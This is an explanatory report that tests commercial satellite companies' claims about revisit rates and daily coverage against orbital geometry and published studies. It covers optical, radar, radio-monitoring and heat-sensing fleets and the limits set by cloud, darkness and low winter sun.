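The range of GSD matters just as much. A 34 cm camera at 518 km produces pixels averaging 1.3 m across when it looks about 60 degrees off-nadir. At that angle it can photograph places anywhere in a corridor about 2,100 km wide, although its swath is only 10 km. If all ten satellites had this reach, each of the six sun-synchronous ones could view a place at 36 degrees north about once a day in daylight. Each of the other four would come within reach between five and six times a day, with the sun high enough on about two of those passes. That makes six daily opportunities from the first group and eight or nine from the second, or 14 to 15 in total, so the claim is credible as a count of opportunities to take a picture.

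That figure does not mean 15 pictures at 30 cm. In a 1.3 m image, a car is between three and four pixels long and little more than one pixel wide, so an analyst might count the cars in a car park but could not tell them from vans. A 1.3 m image would rate about two levels lower on the interpretability scale than Legion's best.

The same arithmetic gives eight or nine looks a day at the equator. At 60 degrees north it gives about ten in spring, all from the sun-synchronous satellites, because the other four can see no further north than about 54 degrees, even at a 60 degree slant. In December it gives none there, because the noon sun is always less than 15 degrees above the horizon. In an older brochure, Maxar claimed 15 visits only for "some areas of the globe", which is more accurate than the present wording.

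The looks are also unevenly spaced through the day. The four inclined satellites allow pictures from dawn to dusk, according to Maxar's *Second pair of WorldView Legion satellites arrive in Florida ahead of launch*, but eoPortal notes that a single one would have long "blackout" periods when most of its passes were in the dark. Even in the ideal case, at 36 degrees latitude on an equinox, the sun is more than 15 degrees above the horizon for only about nine and a half hours. Fifteen evenly spaced looks would then come about every 40 minutes, followed by a gap of more than 14 hours. The average interval is 96 minutes, but a convoy could arrive after the last afternoon look and leave before the first morning look.

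Vantor's ten satellites can look at almost any place within a broad belt of latitudes 15 times a day, but they are far from able to photograph all the land in that belt daily, because on each pass a satellite photographs only a small part of the corridor it can reach. If all ten had a swath as wide as WorldView-1's and took pictures continuously, they would cover less than 7% of the equator in a day. Vantor puts its daily output at 30 cm at 3.5 million square kilometres, about 2% of the world's land.

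### A year of Dove images

The best evidence on how often a monitoring fleet takes pictures comes from a count of the images in its archive. *A global analysis of the temporal availability of PlanetScope* (Roy, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examined all 175.8 million publicly available Dove images from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2020. Between 100 and 133 satellites contributed each month. The study used a grid of 4.7 million points on land, 5.6 km apart, and calculated how many images covered each point and the intervals between them.

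Among the points that had images, the median average interval was 30.3 hours. A point with that average got about 290 images in the 366 days, so it got none on at least 76 days. This is impressive for a fleet of 5 kg satellites. It supports Planet's phrase "near-daily" for most land, but falls short of the daily picture of everything that Planet announced in 2017.

The fleet's images were also less frequent than its size allowed. Most of the satellites were older Doves, and 105 of these could have covered the equator every 24 hours, and places further north or south more often, if they had been perfectly spaced. The actual interval was longer because of imperfect spacing, dark winters at high latitudes and missing images. At that time Planet did not publish an image if its software could not match it to known points on the ground, usually because cloud hid them. The archive therefore leaves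 out some pictures the satellites took, though few of them would have shown much of the ground.

There were no images at 9% of the points. On an even grid, that share represents about 13 million square kilometres, an area larger than Canada, but most of it was in the interior of Greenland and in Antarctica away from the coast. The software has nothing to match on featureless ice, and in winter the sun is too low or below the horizon. Few people go there, so the gap limits the monitoring of human activity much less than its size suggests, although nobody could have found a camp on the inland ice in the archive that year.

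In *Global Revisit Interval Analysis of Landsat-8 -9 and Sentinel-2A -2B Data*, Li and Chen (2020) modelled the orbits of four government satellites with pixels 10 to 30 m wide and found a median average interval of 2.3 days between passes. The Doves came back almost twice as often and had much smaller pixels, though Landsat and Sentinel-2 data are free. This comparison somewhat understates the Doves' lead, because Roy and colleagues measured the time between published images rather than between passes.

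Nearly all the Dove images were taken in the same part of the day. Roy and colleagues found that the most common passing times for the three generations of satellite were 10:03, 10:16 and 10:29 in the morning, and that 90% of each generation's images fell within a span of 1.5 to 2.25 hours. More Doves in these orbits would fill in missed days but would not show the afternoon. A lorry that arrives at a remote site every day at noon and leaves before dusk could go a year without appearing in these images. The next morning's images could still show lasting changes, such as a new building or the track the lorry wears into the ground.

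### What Planet now promises

The median interval of 30.3 hours describes the fleet of 2019–2020, and today's is probably shorter. By August 2021 Planet had replaced the older Doves with SuperDoves, which have a wider swath, so fewer are needed. In July 2023 it also began to publish images that its software could not match to the ground, marking them as previews. Both changes should shorten the intervals in the archive, but the previews add little to a watch on the Earth, because most show heavy cloud and their position is only approximate.

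Planet's descriptions of its present service conflict. On a sales page, Planet offers "complete coverage, even over broad and remote areas" from a fleet that images the landmass every day. But in May, the support page *Does Planet publish daily imagery?* (Machado, 2026) said that Planet "aspires" to daily coverage of land and that some places are missed because of atmospheric conditions and "occasional scheduling or orbit issues". Planet does not image the oceans. The support page fits the evidence better, so users of the Doves can usually expect a picture every day, but it isn't guaranteed.

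Low winter sun predictably limits the fleet's coverage. The Doves take pictures only where the sun is more than 10 degrees above the horizon, and they usually pass between 9:30 and 11:30 in the morning. In Helsinki, the sun is still below 10 degrees at 11:30 from about 20 November to 22 January. Even a fleet large enough to photograph the city every clear day in summer would take no pictures of it during those two months if it kept to the same hours and sun limit.

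## Cloud, darkness and the sensors that work through them

A Dove satellite can pass over a place on schedule, in daylight, and photograph only cloud. Monitoring the ground therefore depends on the time between usable views, which in a cloudy region can be several times longer than the time between images. Radar, radio receivers and heat sensors fill some of the gaps, but each detects only certain kinds of activity.

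### The wait for a usable view

If a fleet has the same chance p of getting a usable view of a place each day, regardless of what happened the day before, the average wait is 1/p days and the chance of getting no usable view in n days is (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.3, the average wait is 3.3 days, but about 8% of weeks (0.7^7) pass without a usable view.

| Daily chance of a usable view | Average wait | Chance of none in 3 days | Chance of none in 7 days | Days needed for a 95% chance of one |
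|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 days | 73% | 48% | 29 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 days | 34% | 8% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 2 days | 13% | 0.8% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 days | 3% | 0.02% | 3 |

The last column matters more than the average to anyone who wants to rely on the watch. At p = 0.3, a view usually comes within three or four days, but it takes nine days to be 95% sure of getting one.

The daily chance of a usable picture is the chance that a satellite takes a picture multiplied by the chance that the sky is clear enough when it does. Launching more satellites raises only the first. Extra passes on the same day also help less than they would if each had an independent chance of a clear view, because the cloud over a town at ten in the morning is usually still there at eleven. If the chances were independent and each were 30%, at least one of Vantor's 15 daily passes would succeed on 99.5% of days. Extra passes help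 a lot under broken cloud but hardly at all under a monsoon overcast.

### Six years over the port of Yokohama

In *Evaluation of the Planet constellation’s daily coverage* (2024), Murata, Imura and Nishinari measured how often Planet's Dove satellites got a usable view of Daikoku Pier, where ships load cars in the Japanese port of Yokohama. They searched for images from every day from 2018 to 2023 and sorted the days by eye. They could see the terminals and ships on 37.1% of days. Cloud hid them on 21.2%, and Planet's archive held no image for the other 41.8%. On average, there was a usable view every 2.7 days.

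The number of usable days varied widely, from 1 to 22 a month. February 2018 had 11 usable days in a row, but there were none in the 29 days from 27 June to 25 July 2019.

If the days were independent, the chance of a 29-day gap starting on a given date would be 0.629^29, or about 1.4 in a million, and the chance of finding one in six years would be roughly 1 in 850. So the days are not independent, and those without a usable view cluster together. The 2019 gap coincided with the Japanese rainy season. If the daily chance of a usable view fell to 0.1 during those weeks, the chance of 29 blank days would be nearly 5%, so bad luck would be enough to explain the gap.

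When cloudy days cluster, the wait for a view is longer even if the yearly average stays the same. If p is 0.6 for half the year and 0.14 for the other half, the average is 0.37, like Yokohama's, but someone who starts waiting on a random date waits about 4.4 days instead of 2.7. In the cloudy half, about 35% of weeks pass without a view.

Planet has renewed the fleet since the 29-day gap. Murata and colleagues found that the number of days without data rose from 2018 to 2020 and fell in 2021. The number then stayed level through 2023, although Planet launched more satellites each year. Even in the best of the six years, 124 days had no image.

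Many of those missing images were probably cloudy. Until July 2023, Planet left out of its archive images that it could not match to the ground, and it blames cloud for about 95% of those failures. A picture every day would have raised the usable share to 64% if the missing days were as clear as the rest, but no number of extra Doves would have raised it above 37% if they were all overcast. Planet's explanation suggests that the true limit is nearer 37%.

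The standard for a usable view was also fairly easy to meet. A typical car carrier is about 200 m long, and the researchers accepted cloudy images as long as the terminals and ships were visible. Their ship counts matched the port's schedule 89% of the time, and most of the errors came from small cargo vessels they had overlooked. Someone searching for an object as small as a hut would have had to reject more of the hazy days.

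Software that filters images by cloud cover may find fewer usable views than the researchers did by eye. One Dove image covers several hundred square kilometres, so the pier can be clear even when most of the image is under cloud. A program that discards every image with more than, say, 50% cloud will lose some of these views.

### Where and when cloud gets in the way

Measurements from the MODIS cameras on NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites show cloud over about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, and over a little more than half of the land. Cloud cover is very uneven. The Sahara, Arabia and the interior of Australia are clear on most days, so a fleet that images them almost daily should get a usable view within a day or two.

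The large areas of land worst affected by cloud lie near the equator, where warm, moist air rises almost all year. They include the Congo Basin and the coast of Gabon, the western Amazon, Borneo and New Guinea. In the cloudier months there, 0.1 is a reasonable guess for the daily chance of a clear view. At that rate, according to the table, it takes a month to be fairly sure of getting one.

Elsewhere the problem is seasonal. The monsoon covers much of India with cloud from June to September, but most of the country has clear skies in winter. Mediterranean skies are clear in summer and cloudier in winter. Northern Europe is often cloudy all year, and most often in winter, when the sun is also low.

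Cloud cover also varies with the time of day. Over tropical land, clouds build as the sun heats the ground, so the Doves' mid-morning passes come before the cloudiest hours. The same schedule is a disadvantage along foggy coasts, where low cloud often lingers until late morning.

Farmers in the tropics tend to clear forest in the dry season, because felled trees have to dry before they will burn. A clearing is therefore more likely to appear when less cloud hides the ground from satellites, although smoke from the burning adds haze.

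### Low sun and polar winter

The Doves stop taking images when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon, because image quality declines below that height. At 10 degrees, a given amount of sunlight spreads over nearly six times as much ground as when the sun is overhead, and it weakens more on its longer path through the air. A Dove can't easily compensate with a longer exposure, because the ground moves past by the width of a pixel every half a millisecond. A 10 m tree also casts a 57 m shadow, which hides a good deal of ground.

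When a satellite passes at 10:30 local solar time on the December solstice, the sun is too low for optical imaging everywhere north of about 54 degrees, including Copenhagen and Moscow. The part of the year when the sun is too low lengthens quickly towards the pole.

| Latitude | Time each year with the 10:30 sun below 10 degrees |
|---|---|
| 60° N (Oslo) | about 11 weeks |
| 70° N (northern Norway) | about 19 weeks |
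| 80° N (Svalbard's northern coast) | about 26 weeks |

The same happens in the south half a year later, but almost the only land that far south is Antarctica.

The orbit sets a separate limit. The Doves' path turns back at 82 degrees of latitude, so their coverage ends at about 81.5 degrees even in midsummer. The areas they miss include the northern tips of Greenland and Canada, with the Canadian military station at Alert, and the centre of Antarctica, with the American station at the South Pole. Few people are in these areas, so the winter gap farther south, which contains cities, ports, mines and military bases, is more serious.

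### How a radar builds a picture

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) provides its own illumination, so it works at night, and its waves pass through cloud. The radar satellites of the Finnish company ICEYE transmit at 9.65 GHz, a wavelength of 3.1 cm, which is more than a thousand times the width of a cloud droplet. ESA's *About ICEYE* describes these satellites in detail.

The satellite sends thousands of short pulses a second down to one side of its track and records the echoes. Echoes from ground farther from the track arrive later, so the delay gives the distance. Two objects produce separate echoes if their distances from the satellite differ by at least c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the pulse's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it contains. ICEYE's older satellites use a bandwidth of up to 299 MHz, which gives a minimum difference of 50 cm. Because the beam hits the ground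 at a slant, that difference corresponds to 1 m along the surface when the beam is 30 degrees from the vertical.

Separating objects along the direction of flight is harder. ICEYE's antenna is 3.2 m long, and its beam is about 6 km wide at a distance of 650 km. A single pulse therefore cannot distinguish two houses within those 6 km if they are the same distance from the satellite. Narrowing the beam to 1 m would take an antenna about 20 km long.

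The solution is to use the satellite's movement. Each house stays in the beam for nearly a second while the satellite flies several kilometres and sends thousands of pulses. The distance to the house changes slightly from pulse to pulse, and so does the phase of the echo, meaning the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. The pattern of these changes depends on where along the track the house stands. For each spot on the ground, a computer corrects all the recorded echoes for the distances to that spot and adds them up. Echoes from the spot reinforce one another, and the others largely cancel. The resulting image is about as sharp as one from an antenna several kilometres long, hence the name "synthetic aperture".

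Radar loses much less detail with height than a telescope does. A more distant object stays in the beam for longer, which offsets the effect of distance, so the theoretical limit on resolution along the track is half the length of the real antenna, or 1.6 m, at any height. A satellite can resolve finer detail by turning its beam to keep one place in view. In ICEYE's dwell mode, the satellite holds its beam on the same spot for up to 25 seconds, during which it flies about 190 km, and it resolves 5 cm along the track.

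ICEYE's radar satellites cover less area at finer resolution. According to ESA, their scan mode covers a strip 100 km wide at about 15 m resolution, strip mode covers 30 km at 3 m, and spot mode covers a patch 5 km across at 1 m.

### What radar shows well and badly

The brightness of a radar image depends on how much of each pulse returns to the satellite. GeekRadar's *MDA CHORUS launches two radar satellites that see at different scales* (2026) explains that smooth water often looks dark, while rough water, vegetation and buildings can scatter energy back. Metal reflects strongly, as do corners where a wall meets the ground, because the pulse bounces off both surfaces and back to the satellite. A steel ship on a calm sea is therefore one of the easiest targets to detect. Oil tanks, pylons, bridges, fences and rows of parked vehicles also stand out.

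Radar can also find changes much smaller than its pixels. If a satellite takes a second image from the same point in space and at the same angle, software can compare the phase of the echoes in each pixel. A movement of 1.6 cm towards the radar shifts the phase by a full cycle, so the comparison can show ground that has sunk by less than a centimetre. It can also show where vehicles have driven over gravel, because the tyres move so many stones that the two echoes no longer match, even though each stone is too small to see. Rain, ploughing and leaves moving in the wind spoil the match too, so the method works best in dry, bare country.

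People find radar images difficult to read. They have no colour, so a green field and a brown one may look the same. Echoes from many small objects within a pixel add up at random and produce a grain called speckle. Averaging several views of the scene reduces the speckle but loses some detail. Tall buildings and mountains appear to lean towards the satellite, and steep slopes hide the ground behind them.

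Moving objects appear in the wrong place because the computer calculates their position from changes in distance as if they were standing still. A lorry driving directly away from the satellite's track at 72 km/h can appear about 850 m from the road. Pulses with a wavelength of 3 cm also bounce off the tops of trees, so a few wooden huts under a forest canopy are as well hidden from this kind of radar as from a camera. Even in the open, a canvas tent may barely show.

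### The commercial radar fleets

ICEYE has the largest commercial radar fleet. ICEYE (2026) counted 76 satellites launched by 7 July, and ESA gives 82 for 2026. SatNews' *ICEYE Launches Three SAR Satellites Including MDA CHORUS X-Band Spacecraft* (2026) reports three more in December, which ESA may already have included. These are all counts of launches, not working satellites, and many of the satellites belong to governments. One of the four that ICEYE launched in July joined its own commercial fleet, and the others went to national customers.

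The published revisit figures are even further apart. ESA gives the fleet's average revisit at the equator as 20 hours. GPS Daily's *ICEYE unveils Gen4 satellite with expanded coverage and sharper SAR imaging* cites "revisit times of under 15 minutes" for defence users.

A radar satellite works by day and by night, so it can take images on all of its roughly 30 daily crossings of the equator. If ICEYE's current fourth-generation satellites can reach ground across a corridor 400 km wide, as the company says, one satellite has a given place on the equator within reach every 3.3 days on average. Four satellites would cut that to 20 hours, so ESA's figure probably describes a much smaller fleet than today's. If all 82 satellites were working and served a single customer, the average would be about an hour. An average of 15 minutes would take about 320 satellites. "Under 15 minutes" therefore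 cannot be the usual wait at the equator, though it could be the shortest gap between two passes or the average somewhere near the poles.

*ICEYE Gen5 radar satellite images down to 11 cm* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that in November 2026 ICEYE announced a fifth generation of radar satellites that resolves 16 cm for all customers and 11 cm for governments. The bandwidths are 1,200 and 1,800 MHz, for which the formula c/2B gives resolutions of 12.5 and 8.3 cm. At about 50 degrees from the vertical, those would become 16 and 11 cm on the ground, so the claims are consistent with the physics. Speckle still makes an 11 cm radar image much harder to interpret than a photograph of the same resolution. For near-continuous monitoring, the more useful improvement may be orbit control that lets a satellite pass over the same place every day from the same angle, as phase comparison requires.

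ICEYE is also building satellites faster. *ICEYE to double radar-satellite capacity by late 2027 as demand surges* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that the company aims to build two a week and that European armed forces are driving the demand.

Smaller fleets run by Umbra and Capella in the United States and by Synspective and iQPS in Japan compete with it. According to the companies' figures up to 2025, their finest resolutions range from 16 cm for Umbra to 46 cm for iQPS. Synspective has flown at least 14 satellites. iQPS has planned a fleet of 36, which it expects will image a place about every ten minutes on average once complete.

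These are all essentially tasked satellites, so their revisit figures, like Vantor's, count chances to take an image. No company sells daily radar images of all land comparable to the Doves' optical coverage. The European Union's Sentinel-1 satellites come closest, imaging most land every 6 to 12 days at a resolution of about 20 m, and their data are free.

The Canadian company MDA Space is trying to combine wide coverage with close detail. On 4 December 2026 it launched a satellite that can image a swath up to 700 km wide, along with an ICEYE satellite that follows the same ground track and can image a small area at 25 cm resolution. GeekRadar points out that the 25 cm figure does not indicate how much detail is available across the 700 km swath. MDA expects commercial service to begin in 2027.

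### Locating radio transmitters

Some satellites detect radio signals instead of taking pictures. The American company HawkEye 360 has 30 of them, and according to Scientific American they can revisit most places every hour or so.

The satellites fly in groups of three. When a ship's radar sends out a pulse, the pulse reaches the three at slightly different times. If it arrives at one satellite a microsecond before another, the ship is 300 m closer to the first, which narrows the ship's position to a curve on the Earth's surface. The third satellite supplies another curve, and the ship is where the two cross. Differences in the frequency each satellite receives, caused by the satellites' motion, help refine the position.

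An hourly revisit is plausible because a receiver covers far more ground than a camera. A group of satellites 550 km up can pick up transmitters across a corridor about 3,300 km wide if the satellites need to be at least 10 degrees above the transmitter's horizon. Ten such groups would pass within range of a place on the equator about 25 times a day, in any weather and at any hour.

The satellites can detect people below only if they transmit while a group is overhead. A captain can switch off the transponder that reports the ship's identity and position, or make it report false ones, but will usually want to keep the navigation radar on, which reveals the ship to the satellites. The satellites can also detect jamming of GPS navigation signals, a sign that someone on the ground has something to protect.

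Short transmissions are much harder to catch. A receiver that passes over hourly and stays in range for about six minutes has roughly a one in five chance of being overhead during a five-minute signal. In *Space-Based GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Detection Evaluation Through Multi-Satellite Data Integration*, Boumeftah, Klimas and Karabulut Kurt (2026) simulated 1,000 emissions at random places and times in the tropics and subtropics. They checked these against the actual positions, on two days in December 2025, of seven NASA research satellites that were built to measure ocean winds but also pick up interference with GPS. A single satellite came within range of a five-minute emission 2% of the time, and at least one of the seven did so 11.5% of the time. These figures overstate the chance of detection, because the simulation counted an emission as detected whenever a satellite was close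 enough, however weak the signal.

A transmitter's power also affects whether a radio satellite can detect it. A ship's radar sends out pulses of several kilowatts, while a mobile phone transmits at about a watt or less, close to many other phones. A radio satellite cannot detect people who use cables, carry messages by hand or avoid transmitting, whatever they are building.

### Fires and other heat

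Heat sensors also work in the dark, but not through thick cloud. They detect fires by measuring infrared light with a wavelength of about 4 micrometres. At that wavelength, burning material at 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C) shines about 4,500 times as brightly as the same area of ground at 300 kelvin (27°C). At 11 micrometres the ratio is less than 30. A pixel that is unusually bright at 4 micrometres but fairly ordinary at 11 therefore probably contains a small, very hot source rather than sun-warmed rock.

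The contrast is so strong that a sensor can detect a fire far smaller than one of its pixels. The main civilian fire sensor today, VIIRS, flies on American weather satellites and has pixels 375 m wide. A fire of about 31 square metres at 1,000 kelvin doubles the brightness of one of these pixels at 4 micrometres. A campfire of one square metre adds only 3%, as much as warming the whole pixel by less than a degree. Ordinary ground varies by more than that from one pixel to the next, so the sensor misses the campfire.

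On a clear night it is thus easy to find people who burn a felled hectare of forest, flare gas from an oil well or run a large open furnace, but not people who cook on a stove. VIIRS also has a band for faint visible light, which records towns and even single fishing boats that use bright lamps to attract their catch, though boats can avoid detection in this band by switching off their lamps.

VIIRS passes over at about 1:30 p.m. and 1:30 a.m. Terra used to add a morning and a night pass, with coarser 1 km pixels, but NASA's *Terra Science Ends on December 1, 2026* announces the end of that record. The geostationary GOES satellites can check for fires far more often, but their heat pixels are at least 2 km wide, and by the same calculation, doubling the brightness of one pixel takes about 900 square metres of flame.

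## Daily capacity and the move towards persistent coverage

A fleet's daily capacity is the area it can photograph in a day at a given resolution, and it is limited even in clear daylight. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so a fleet needs at least that much daily capacity to photograph all of it every day.

### How much land a fleet can photograph in a day

Morić's survey, which uses data from September 2021, gives the daily capacity of Planet's Doves as 200 million square kilometres. Planet's own overview of its fleets, as it stood in August 2026, gives "up to" 300 million.

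The two figures probably describe different fleets. Morić's survey still listed all three generations of Dove, and the older ones imaged strips 25 km wide instead of 32.5 km. With the same number of satellites, the wider strip would raise 200 million to 260 million. The rest of the difference may be because 300 million is an "up to" figure, which gives the total for the best day.

Both figures exceed the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land, but a fleet must photograph some ground twice to miss none, because its image strips overlap away from the equator. Given where the land lies, covering the 135 million square kilometres outside Antarctica once takes about 190 million square kilometres of images. The 2021 figure is therefore barely enough to photograph each place once a day, and the 2026 figure is enough for about one and a half times a day.

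Customers received less than that in the past. In 2019–2020, a typical point on land had a published Dove image every 30.3 hours, which works out at roughly 110 million square kilometres a day.

Vantor's ten satellites collect about 3.5 million square kilometres of imagery a day at 30 cm resolution. They would need about 43 days to photograph all the Earth's land once, assuming clear skies, no repeat images and no customer orders. Cloud would make a real survey take at least twice as long, and much longer in the wet tropics.

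Vantor puts the fleet's total daily collection at the area of Australia, or about 7.7 million square kilometres. Seven of the ten satellites can take 30 cm class images, according to Maxar (2025), and these seven collect about 0.5 million square kilometres each, or 3.5 million in total. The other 4.2 million must then come from WorldView-1, WorldView-2 and GeoEye-1, which have pixels about 50 cm wide and would each collect some 1.4 million square kilometres.

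Vantor's three old satellites went into orbit between 2007 and 2009. BlackSky (2025) argued that large-area satellites are wearing out and that their owners are replacing them with ones of lower capacity. BlackSky has an interest in saying this because it hopes to sell an alternative, but Vantor's figures support the claim. If the three satellites failed, Vantor would lose more than half of the area it can photograph in a day.

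Sharper pictures cost so much capacity because the number of pixels grows with the square of the detail.

| Pixel size | Pixels in one image of all land | Compared with 3.7 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 m | 11 trillion | 1 |
| 1 m | 149 trillion | 14 |
| 50 cm | 600 trillion | 55 |
| 30 cm | 1,660 trillion | 152 |

The Doves image 300 million square kilometres a day, recording about 22 trillion pixels. Vantor's seven sharpest satellites record nearly 40 trillion but cover about a fortieth of the land. The Doves still produce more data, because they record eight colour bands at every pixel and a Vantor satellite records only one at full sharpness. At 3.7 m resolution, Vantor's pixel count would be enough to cover all land three times a day, but its cameras cannot zoom out.

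### Reaching any place and photographing every place

Persistent coverage means viewing a place so often that little can happen between views. Companies use the phrase to mean they can photograph any chosen place at almost any time. Keeping a near-continuous watch on places no one has chosen in advance would require them to photograph every place, which is far harder.

The number of satellites needed for access follows from geometry. Suppose a satellite at height h can turn its camera up to an angle θ away from straight down, and the Earth's radius is R. The ground within its reach is a circle whose radius, measured as an angle at the Earth's centre, is

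λ = arcsin((R + h)/R × sin θ) − θ

and the circle's area is 2πR²(1 − cos λ). At 518 km and 45 degrees, the height of the Legions and a fairly steep slant, λ is 4.9 degrees and the area about 0.92 million square kilometres. The Earth's surface is 554 times as large. Circles have to overlap by about 21% to leave no gaps, so keeping every point on Earth within reach at all times takes at least 670 satellites.

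| Furthest angle from straight down | Pixels of a Legion camera at that angle | Area within reach | Satellites needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 37 cm | 0.11 million km² | 5,500 |
| 45° | 50 by 78 cm | 0.92 million km² | 670 |
| 60° | about 1.3 m | 3.5 million km² | 180 |

These figures are minimums, because satellites on crossing paths cannot stay in the ideal pattern. At any moment, about half of them would be over the night side of the Earth, and most would be over the sea.

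Even with 670 satellites in orbit, very little of the Earth's surface would be photographed at any given moment. Each satellite could photograph anywhere within a corridor about 1,080 km wide, but would capture a strip only 10 km wide, less than 1% of that width. Someone could have a chosen site photographed within minutes in daylight, while a place 50 km away went unrecorded.

Imaging all land every hour at 30 cm would take about 1,000 times Vantor's present capacity, or about 7,000 satellites like its seven sharpest. Imaging only in daylight would halve that. At two bytes per pixel, 24 hours of hourly images would fill about 80 petabytes before compression. Morić reports that Maxar's archive, built up since the early 2000s, held a little over 100 petabytes in 2021.

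Access is still very useful for tracking moving targets. Nuclear-armed states put some of their missiles on lorries so that an enemy cannot be sure where they are. A launcher travelling at 50 km/h could be anywhere within 100 km after two hours, an area of about 31,000 square kilometres. After 15 minutes it must be within 12.5 km, an area of about 500 square kilometres. Looking eight times as often therefore cuts the area of each search by a factor of 64, and roads limit it further. Morić thinks it may soon become possible to locate such launchers, but adds that this is far from being able to destroy them all at once.

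Large construction can be monitored with less frequent images. A history that Morić quotes in the same slides says American film satellites had photographed all 25 of the Soviet Union's intercontinental missile complexes by June 1964. In 1968 an intelligence report stated that the Soviets had established no new ones in the past year. Occasional images were sufficient because they covered enough of the country and a missile complex takes many months to build.

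### The fleets that companies plan

The table lists the main announced plans. Vantor's plans come from Vantor (2026), and the plans for Planet's Pelicans come from Planet. BlackSky (2026) gives the latest date for AROS, a wide-area satellite. The plans for Satellogic, an operator founded in Argentina, and for the Chinese fleets come from Morić's 2021 survey, so they are five years old.

| Fleet | Design claim | Planned date | Date of statement |
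|---|---|---|---|
| Vantor Pulse | more than 10 satellites, 40 cm class | first in 2027 | April 2026 |
| Vantor Vantage | 20 cm class | first two in 2029 | April 2026 |
| Planet Pelican, next generation | up to 30 cm class | 2026 | November 2025 |
| BlackSky AROS | maps and searches whole countries | flight-ready in 2028 | June 2026 |
| Satellogic | 300 satellites, all land daily at 1 m | long term | September 2021 |
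| Jilin-1 (China) | 138 satellites, revisit under 10 minutes | 2030 | September 2021 |
| SuperView (China) | 24 satellites, four of them radar | none given | September 2021 |
| Zhuhai (China) | 34 satellites, including radar and infrared | none given | September 2021 |

Vantor expects its enlarged fleet to photograph the same place "as frequently as every 15 minutes". Via Satellite dropped "as frequently as" and reported that the Pulse satellites can revisit a location every 15 minutes. At a latitude of 36 degrees, each of the four Legions in tilted orbits offers about two looks a day, or chances to photograph a site in daylight. Eleven Pulses with similar orbits and reach would add 23 looks to the present fleet's 15, giving an average of one every 15 minutes during the nine and a half hours when the sun is high enough. The claim is plausible at that latitude in daylight if it counts every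 chance to take a picture, including very slanted views. Vantor also promises five times the present revisit rate, which at this latitude would mean 75 looks a day and require nearly 30 Pulses.

Pulse would do less for the rest of the land. If each Pulse satellite collects as much as one of Vantor's sharper satellites does now, ten of them would shorten a cloudless survey of all land from 43 days to about 18. Vantage's main benefit is detail, since a 20 cm picture needs 2.25 times as many pixels as a 30 cm picture of the same ground. In June, Vantor (2026) said it was designing Vantage to take more pictures on each pass and deliver intelligence within a few minutes.

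Planet had launched six Pelicans by November 2025, when the fifth and sixth went up with 36 new SuperDoves. Its August 2026 overview lists only three, so either some were not yet in service or the overview was out of date. All six are tasked satellites, as are the planned ones with 30 cm resolution.

The August overview leaves out Owl, a monitoring satellite Planet has also announced, with pixels of about 1 m. A daily 1 m image of all land would be a bigger step towards a near-continuous watch than any of the sharper tasked fleets. The hut that covers a pixel or two in a Dove image would cover about 20 pixels at 1 m, enough to detect it easily in the open. Such a fleet would have to record 14 times as many pixels as the Doves do for one complete picture. Satellogic, which regards 1 m as the best resolution for monitoring economic activity, had the same goal in 2021 but only 22 satellites.

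BlackSky's AROS satellites are for broad-area search, which means looking across a large region for something whose location is unknown. Via Satellite's *NRO Awards BlackSky Multi-Million Dollar Modification to Accelerate AROS Development* (2026) reports that the company first hoped to launch them as early as 2027, and gives the new date as 2028. The 2028 target is for one flight-ready spacecraft, which would still be far from a fleet. Breaking Defense reports that BlackSky had funded the work itself since 2023, until the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the American spy satellites, added an eight-figure sum to an existing contract.

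The company has also slowed its Gen-3 programme. MBIE (2026), New Zealand's business ministry, lists a permit dated 30 April for 26 Gen-3 satellites. But Wall reports in *BlackSky Trims Gen-3 2026 Deployment Plan* that testing of earlier spacecraft turned up problems, and the company now aims to have eight or nine in orbit by the end of 2026. Others have ordered Gen-3s. Jewett (2026), in *Loft Orbital, Marlan Space to Build AI Constellation to Serve France, Europe*, describes a $1 billion investment in a fleet that will carry AI. According to BlackSky (2026), the fleet is to have fifty satellites, including Gen-3s.

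China's Jilin-1 constellation had launched 190 satellites by July 2026, exceeding its plan of 138 by 2030. The promised revisit time of under 10 minutes at any location is harder to accept. If 138 satellites in near-polar orbits could each look 45 degrees to the side, a place on the equator would come into view about every 13 minutes on average. That average includes night passes, which most of the fleet's cameras cannot use. At 60 degrees, the average would fall below seven minutes, but the pixels would be far coarser.

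Morić lists a Jilin-1 model with a swath of 135 km and a resolution of 4 m. It is nearly as sharp as a Dove, and its swath is four times as wide. By the formula for daily coverage of the equator, 20 of these satellites would cover as much as 81 SuperDoves, so a second daily watch on all land would not need hundreds of satellites.

Past plans are a mixed guide to the current ones, since launch counts have met or beaten forecasts about as often as they have missed them. In 2021 ICEYE had 11 radar satellites and was planning 18, and by July 2026 it had launched 76. HawkEye 360 planned 30 radio satellites and has them. But the Japanese radar company iQPS has not completed the 36 satellites it planned to have by 2025, and Planet did not launch its first Pelicans in 2022 as it had expected. Morić recorded a plan for six Legions to collect 5 million square kilometres a day, but Vantor now claims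 3.5 million at 30 cm for those six and WorldView-3 together, a shortfall of at least 30%. This is the only plan for optical capacity at 30 cm that can be checked.

### Morić's combined fleet

To estimate what all commercial satellites could do together, Morić combined the 300 systems in his survey, all with a resolution of 5 m or better, into one simulated fleet and calculated how often it could observe each place. In the Northern Hemisphere, the average interval between observations was under six hours with optical satellites alone and under two hours with radar included. Scientific American summarized this as "every few hours" for every spot on the planet.

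That is true of any single spot, but not of all land at once. Photographing all land every six hours would take about 600 million square kilometres of capacity a day, even without any overlap, which is three times what the Doves had in 2021. Doing so every two hours would take 1,800 million. The other optical satellites would have added little, since Vantor's whole fleet collects less than 8 million square kilometres a day. Morić calls the result potential coverage, and he applied it to newly discovered missile fields in China, where images a few hours apart would be enough to detect construction and the loading of missiles. Because the locations of these fields are known, satellites can be pointed at them using a tiny share of the capacity.

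The optical average also does not show the gap at night. Companies have launched many more satellites since 2021, so a repeat of the simulation would probably give shorter intervals, but with the same gap at night unless radar filled it.

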